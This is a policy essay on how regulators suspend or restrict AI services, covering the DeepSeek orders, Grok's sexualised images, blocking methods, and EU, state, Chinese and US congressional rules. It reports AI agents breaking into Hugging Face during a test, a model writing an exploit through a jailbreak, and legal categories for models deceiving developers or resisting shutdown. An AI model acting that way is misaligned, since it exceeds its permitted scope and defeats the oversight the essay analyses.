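The Italian regulator, the Garante, confirmed that by 30 January the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but found that the website still worked in Italy and existing users could log in as before. New users had trouble registering, which DeepSeek blamed on large-scale attacks against its systems. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek plainly did offer its service to people in Italy and ordered the company to stop processing their data immediately.

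The Garante found several violations. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not explain the legal basis for each use of data. The company stored the data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, and it had not appointed a representative in the EU. The Garante used the same power as it had against ChatGPT, but it called this restriction "definitive" and listed no conditions for lifting it. The restriction may still not have been final, since the regulator opened a full investigation at the same time and reserved the right to decide otherwise at the end.

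The companies' replies probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI had offered to cooperate within days, so the Garante could negotiate conditions with it. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, so giving it a list of improvements would have achieved little. The order threatened fines and criminal penalties for disobedience, but these would be hard to enforce against companies in Hangzhou and Beijing with no European representative.

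Two weeks later, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a gentler approach and recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service while it made improvements. DeepSeek agreed, according to Fortune (2025). The app was removed from Korean app stores at 6 pm on Saturday 15 February. DeepSeek admitted partly neglecting Korean privacy law, and had appointed legal representatives in the country the week before, according to The Edge Malaysia (2025).

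Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* calls the suspension an order, but the commission's press release, as Fortune quoted it, describes a recommendation that the company accepted. That makes it more like the White House's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 than Lutnick's letter. The commission was concerned about DeepSeek's privacy policy and about app functions that communicated with third parties. It expected the necessary changes to take a long time and said the suspension would last until DeepSeek had made them.

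The suspension covered only new downloads. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. Asia Business Daily reported that the commission advised both groups not to enter personal information. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, since people often reveal things about themselves when they ask a chatbot a question. The suspension slowed DeepSeek's growth in South Korea, but existing users had to rely mainly on their own caution.

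### Why an order against the app does not reach the weights

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so people can run the models without using its app or website. The Italian order did not affect the weights. It named two companies and restricted their data processing through the DeepSeek service, which the Garante defined as the app, the website, the software and related services.

Suppose a hospital in Bologna had downloaded the weights a week before the order and was running the model on its own servers to summarise medical notes. It could have continued, because DeepSeek would have received none of the patients' data and so would have had no processing to stop. The hospital would still have had to obey the GDPR, but that would have been a separate matter between it and the Garante.

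For a privacy regulator, this gap is not very serious. The Garante was worried partly because people's conversations were going to servers in China, and a private copy in Bologna doesn't send them anywhere. Running a private copy is a good way to use DeepSeek's model without giving DeepSeek any data. Local copies wouldn't resolve an objection to the training, such as the one the Garante raised about ChatGPT, because a model trained on unlawfully collected data is the same wherever it runs. But the Garante did not raise that objection in its DeepSeek order.

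The gap matters far more if the government worries about what the model can do, since private copies run without the provider's safeguards. Withdrawing the app might make things slightly worse by moving some users off a service that could be monitored and onto private copies, which nobody can monitor.

Officials could still order the developer or a file-sharing site to take the weights down, which would make new copies harder to find. They could also order hosting companies within their territory to stop running the model for customers. This could affect many people, because the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than an ordinary laptop has. But neither measure would delete copies people had already downloaded, and anyone with a copy could post it again from another country.

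When Lutnick restricted Fable 5, Anthropic was able to cut off every user worldwide within hours because it held the only copies of the weights. A government that wanted the same result with an open-weight model would have to act before the developer published the weights.

### Grok and the images of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could have Grok alter a photograph of a real person by giving it a short instruction. People used it to make images of children undressed and in sexualised poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

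Jailbreaks can hardly explain abuse on that scale if a simple request was enough. Vergnolle believes xAI had removed the necessary safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites press reports of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, the year the chatbot reached an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Some of her other evidence comes from accusations in undecided lawsuits.

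Indonesia and Malaysia responded by blocking access to Grok. British and EU regulators opened investigations, which take longer and leave the service running in the meantime. The European Commission's investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, almost a year after the images spread. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began its investigation after widespread reports of the images. Ofcom (2026) published an update on 14 October, along with an assessment of how X handles reports of hate and terrorist content. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Ofcom still had serious concerns about that content, a separate issue from Grok.

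The Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. It can therefore ask whether X should have foreseen the problem, as well as whether X later fixed it. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform a "low risk item".

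Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three versions is either part of X or closely enough related to belong in X's reports. X could argue that Grok is a separate product from another company, but this conclusion seems the strongest part of her case because it rests on X's own reports. It also matters beyond Grok because a platform that can decide which products to assess can leave out the riskiest ones.

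She also warns that the US government is pressing the Commission hard to enforce the Act less strictly. The EU's new ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs began to apply the week she wrote, but she doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the old ones vigorously. An investigation that takes most of a year also does little for the people in the pictures, who needed X to stop Grok from making more such images right away.

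### How a country blocks an AI service

A government that wants to make a hosted model unavailable in its territory can approach the company that runs it, app stores or internet service providers.

| Method | Who carries it out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking by location | The provider refuses connections that seem to come from the country | People who disguise their location |
| Removal from app stores | Apple and Google stop offering the app in the country's stores | Copies already installed, and the website |
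| Blocking on the network | Internet and mobile operators refuse to connect customers to the service | People who disguise their location, copies of the site at new addresses, and the same model inside another service |

Blocking by location is usually the most thorough of these if the company cooperates. The provider checks the internet address a request comes from, which generally reveals the country. It can block the website, the app and the API together, and lift the block just as easily. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats the block by routing traffic through a computer in another country.

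OpenAI could comply with the Italian order in this way because the order covered people in Italy. Lutnick's order applied to people based on their nationality, so Anthropic could not do the same in June 2026.

App stores are a convenient target because two companies control most of the market and both organise their stores by country. But the DeepSeek cases showed that removal mainly affects people who have not yet installed the app.

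If a company won't cooperate, a government needs network operators to block access to its service. Operators can refuse to connect customers to a website, but they generally can't see inside encrypted traffic, so they can't easily block one feature of a larger service. An operator could block Grok's own website, for example, but the version inside X would stay available unless the government was willing to block the whole social network.

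In Britain, Ofcom has to go to court for this kind of order. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explains the process and what he sees as its shortcomings in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. A court can grant "business disruption measures" that cut into a service's British income or block it entirely. But Ofcom can begin the process only while the service is breaking the rules. If a company blocks British users or takes its site down, it is no longer in breach and Ofcom can't get an order, even though the company could restore access at any time.

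The same would presumably apply to a chatbot. If xAI stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs, Ofcom could still pursue the company for what Grok had already done, but would probably have no grounds for a blocking order. Griffiths would like to be able to apply for one pre-emptively. He would also like courts to be able to extend an order automatically to copies of a blocked site, and to grant one when a company refuses to pay a fine. Fines are hard to collect from foreign companies with no British assets, and the Garante would have a similar problem with DeepSeek.

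The British system is weakest in emergencies. Ofcom can ask a court for an interim order, but in practice it needs almost as much evidence as for a full one. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent action itself, within limits. That would bring Ofcom closer to the Garante, which stopped ChatGPT with an emergency decision by its president. It would also remove the independent check that a court provides before a service is cut off. Without that check, customers have to sue afterwards, as Legion LegalTech did when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

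### Checking that a company has fixed the problem

How easily a regulator can verify a fix depends a lot on why it acted. Most of the changes OpenAI made in April 2023 were visible to anyone. An official could read the notice, try the opt-out form and see whether the registration page asked for a date of birth. It would have been much harder to confirm that OpenAI was really leaving out the data of people who objected, because that happens inside the company. A fix to DeepSeek's storage of data in China would also be hard to verify, since the company could move Italian users' data to a server in Europe and still keep a copy in Hangzhou.

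With sexualised images, the standard is clearer but a fix is harder to test. Nobody has to measure capability gain, because an abusive picture of a real child is illegal and harmful even if other programs could have made it. Officials could check part of a fix by asking Grok to undress an adult volunteer in a photograph. They can't safely do the equivalent for children, because the test would create an illegal image if the safeguard failed. Even if Grok refused a hundred direct requests, a less direct one might still work. Once xAI has added proper safeguards, anyone who gets such an image past them has found a jailbreak, and regulators must then decide, as US officials had to with Fable 5, how many successful attempts to tolerate before calling the safeguards inadequate.

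A fix is hardest to verify when a government suspends a model on national security grounds, partly because the government may not say what it wants. Twelve days after its emergency order, the Garante published nine conditions with deadlines, so OpenAI knew what it had to do and the public could see where it fell short. Lutnick published no such list for Fable 5, and it remained unclear which of Anthropic's changes had persuaded him. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a privacy notice is easier to specify than the strength of a classifier, and officials may have had intelligence they couldn't reveal. But Lutnick could have stated how reliably the new classifier had to block the reported technique, and who would test it, without revealing any intelligence.

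## Laws that let governments restrict a model or require incident reports

The Garante suspended ChatGPT under a privacy law, and Lutnick restricted Fable 5 under export controls, because neither had a law written for restricting AI. The European Union and China now have rules that let officials take an AI model or service off the market. California requires AI companies to report serious incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed a comparable law, but House members introduced two bills in July 2026 that would create emergency powers to shut down a model.

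### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, its term for models such as Claude and GPT that can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

The power to withdraw a model is in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a company:

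- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The Commission can enforce these "requests" by fining companies that don't comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the steps that can come first. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through an API or to the source code. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers during this dialogue to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. That resembles how Anthropic and Lutnick settled in June, except that the Commission would have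 to issue a formal decision.

The dialogue is optional, though. Article 93 also requires an evaluation only before the Commission asks a company to reduce a risk, not before a withdrawal, which is the most drastic measure. EU law generally requires officials to act proportionately, so the Commission would probably struggle to defend a withdrawal without a technical evaluation, but the article doesn't prohibit such a withdrawal or limit how long it can last.

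According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the company's right to be heard comes from an older EU product safety regulation, which the AI Act applies to AI models. Officials must give their exact reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The company can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

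These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them against Fable 5 in June. A later EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended other parts of the Act, but the official text as of 27 July shows no change to Article 93.

### Incident deadlines in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

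| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

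### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
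- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some incident categories to cases that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

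New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same definitions as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act's main advantage over California's law is a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

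| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
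| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Probably $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Power to suspend a model | None | None |

The New York penalty is uncertain because summaries of the law differ. Morrison Foerster's first alert and BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill give the higher figure for repeat violations. The firm's later alert, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, gives a cap of $1 million per violation. Either amount is small for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

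These laws don't let officials in either state suspend a model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that rule.

California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says New York's annual reports begin in 2028. Officials in both states may pass incident reports to other authorities, so the federal government could receive a report filed in California.

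### Whether Anthropic would have had to report the Amazon finding

Suppose all these rules had been in force on 11 June, and that Fable 5 was trained with enough computing power for each to apply. The second assumption may not hold for the American laws, because a company can build a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Amazon had reported privately that Fable 5 found known flaws and wrote one exploit, and nobody was harmed.

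| Rule | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Almost certainly not | No serious harm or breach occurred |
| California's SB 53 | No | It fits none of the four categories |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | It fits none of the four categories |
| RAISE Act, as first introduced | Possibly | A "critical failure" of technical controls could count |

According to the New York State Senate's record, the early New York bill counted such a failure only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Sacks and Anthropic would presumably have disagreed about whether the Amazon finding met that standard. The reporting duty would have started the argument over severity earlier but wouldn't have settled it.

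The Code does ask companies to update their safety report on a model, and send the update to the AI Office, if they have good reason to think their case for its safety has been materially undermined. A universal jailbreak might meet that test. Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor, so it would probably have concluded that the finding didn't meet the test.

It seems reasonable not to require a report of every jailbreak like Amazon's, since officials would receive many reports of little importance. But the state laws also omit much worse cases. If a criminal gang jailbroke a model, used it to write an exploit and directed an attack that caused $2 billion of damage to a bank, the developer might have no duty to report it. In both states, the definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not help with cyberattacks.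 A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

The EU rules would cover this kind of incident better because they don't depend on how much the model did by itself. Anthropic would probably have had to report something like the 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign to the AI Office within five days of learning about it. California law probably wouldn't have required a report, since people approved the campaign's main steps and there is no sign of damage on the required scale.

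Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring reports of jailbreaks above a certain severity, even if nobody has yet used them to cause harm. They would need an agreed severity scale, and perhaps an outside body to check the scores. For now, Anthropic's promise to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks goes further than either state's law, but it covers only one company and lets that company decide which jailbreaks are significant.

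### Suspension under China's rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use that isn't offered to the public.

Article 21 lets the authorities punish a provider under China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover the violation, the authorities can issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, have other organisations block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

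These powers are easier to trigger than the EU's. The Measures ban content that undermines state power or national unity, as well as material commonly banned elsewhere, so officials could suspend a chatbot for its political answers without showing a risk of mass harm. The Measures set no limit on how long a suspension can last. A company can seek a review or sue under China's general administrative law, but the Measures don't provide a faster appeal for suspensions.

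The Chinese rules also require more reporting in one respect. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, adjust the model and inform the authorities. It must also act against users who use the service to break the law, and report them. A provider could therefore have to report a jailbreak that produced illegal content even if it caused no harm. But the duty depends on whether the content was illegal, which is a poor measure of how much it would help an attacker.

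### The two bills in Congress and Amodei's plan

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also bipartisan, the same day. Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that members of Congress were treating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason for more regulation.

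On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rather than proposing a bill. One principle would let the government block a model's release, or its training and internal use. The table compares that power with the emergency powers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Question | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Amodei's plan |
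|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing 10 deaths | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who decides? | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA | The government, with no agency named |
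| On what evidence? | A preliminary judgement at first, then a written finding | A determination that an incident occurred | Mandatory tests by agencies or licensed outside testers |
| For how long? | Up to 45 days, then 90-day periods that the secretary can renew | No stated limit | Not specified |
| With what appeal? | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a court once the order is final | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, or to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | A "well-defined administrative process", without details |

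#### How the FRONTIER Act would have applied in June

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed safeguards. Before issuing a first, provisional order, the secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would have to describe the risk, any available fix and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Once the company met those conditions, the secretary would have to lift the restrictions. Lutnick published no such conditions in June.

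At the hearing, the secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. This would have helped Anthropic a lot in June. The bill also lets an order apply only to certain users, or only to a model without specified safeguards. Under that provision, Lutnick could have let Anthropic sell Fable 5 once it blocked the technique Amazon reported.

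But the appeal might have come too late. Anthropic could have requested a hearing immediately, but the secretary would have had 30 days to decide. Except on constitutional grounds, courts couldn't have reviewed a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, so the shutdown could have ended before any court considered whether the evidence justified it. Legion LegalTech's claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers would also have had to wait. The bill gives only the developer a hearing, so customers would have had no say.

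It is also doubtful whether the Amazon finding would have met the threshold. Unlike the state laws, the bill includes help with cyber weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk, but only if that help "is not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that GPT-5.5, Kimi and its own older models offered the same help. A separate exclusion for public information is narrower because it covers only information accessible "from a source other than a foundation model".

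That wording avoids a problem with Anthropic's severity scale, because a lab couldn't excuse a jailbreak by pointing to a competitor's model, only to a textbook, a website or an ordinary tool. However, the phrase "not publicly available" may still allow comparison with other models, so a court would have to decide how to read the two provisions together.

The bill would make this power the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary could still use export controls to issue an order like Lutnick's by giving the same reason he did, that foreign military intelligence might use the models, which isn't the same as a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The company would then have to persuade a court that the real reason was a catastrophic risk.

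#### How the AI Kill Switch Act and Amodei's plan would have applied

The homeland security secretary probably couldn't have used the AI Kill Switch Act against Fable 5 in June. The bill requires an incident outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Amazon's researchers found the bypass through testing. A criminal's use of a jailbreak could count, since the developer didn't intend it, but only after it had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill mainly addresses models that escape control, so it would do little to prevent the first serious attack using a jailbreak.

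The testing exclusion could cause trouble even for that purpose. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, and an agent that breaks into another company has left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could argue that the attack was still part of a test.

The bill would let a company go to court much sooner than the FRONTIER Act would. But an order would have no expiry date, and a petition the secretary ignored for five days would count as refused. The company could also be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. Congress could combine the better parts of the two bills by giving every order an expiry date and letting a court review it from the first day.

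Amodei's plan is too general to tell what would have happened in June under it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the part about blocking "commercial model releases", which doesn't clearly include withdrawing a model already on sale. Mandatory testing before launch might have found the bypass earlier, or it might have missed it.

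Most of Amodei's other principles concern what happens inside the labs. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it, let outside evaluators work alongside their staff and disclose serious incidents. He also wants limits on how quickly companies use new models to build better ones. These measures would give officials better evidence before they used an emergency power. The emergency provisions in the two bills can't provide that evidence by themselves.

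### The risk of favouritism

A government could use the power to shut down one company's product to help its competitors or to punish its executives for their politics. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since Judge Lin found retaliation in the Pentagon case. In June, Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models but not GPT-5.5.

Supporters of a new law can reply that the government already has this power, since Lutnick used it with almost no procedure. A statute that required written reasons and a hearing would make abuse harder. Courts also often ask whether an agency has treated similar cases alike, so a company could cite a published order issued to a competitor to argue that officials had singled the company out.

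That reply is strong for the FRONTIER Act's final orders, which the secretary would have to publish, with redactions for security and trade secrets. It is weaker for provisional orders, because the secretary wouldn't have to publish them, though Congress would receive a copy within three days. The secretary would also appoint the official who advises on the order, could choose the hearing officer, and would be responsible for the final decision.

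The bill would create another independent source of evidence by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards. That organisation would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, but the secretary could act without such a warning. Congress could reduce the danger of favouritism by requiring an outside technical assessment before any final order and by letting someone outside the department decide appeals.

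*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises a more practical problem. The bill makes a new under secretary for AI security responsible for writing rules, licensing assessors and reviewing incident reports, but it establishes the post mainly through a line in its definitions. An office without enough technical staff would have to rely more on the companies' claims, or on people who had recently spoken to the secretary.

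### The cost to defenders

The security experts who protested in June thought the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers, and the same objection applies to any law that makes shutdowns easier.

Rep. Lieu's office argues that companies able to shut down their AI agents "will ship faster" and win customers in riskier markets. That may be true of businesses nervous about agents, but it doesn't help defenders who lose access to their model in a shutdown.

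A better reply is that the bills would allow narrower orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use, and would require officials to consider slowing a model down or disabling one feature. When writing these rules, officials would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could exempt vetted defenders from the start, whereas Lutnick exempted some Mythos 5 users only after two weeks.

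But having these options doesn't oblige officials to choose the narrowest one. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, while the FRONTIER Act has no similar rule for the secretary. Requiring officials to explain why a narrower order wouldn't work would be a simple improvement and would give a court something specific to review.

### State laws and the prospects for a federal one

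The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the provision targets. Amodei, by contrast, says a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

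The federal reporting rules would be stricter than California's in some ways. Companies would have 72 hours to report, and would have to report stolen weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million per day of violation. But a state probably couldn't require reports of serious jailbreaks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also criticises the bill for dropping an earlier draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could report an incident confidentially but would have no new protection against being fired for it.

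Dangerous models may increasingly fall below the 10^26 threshold that three American laws and proposals use, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it.

Neither bill is likely to pass in its current form soon. LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*) listed that bill as still in committee in September, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority, but Trump could veto what they pass. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have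 had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Until Congress acts, a commerce secretary who wants to take a model off the market quickly will probably have to rely on export controls again.
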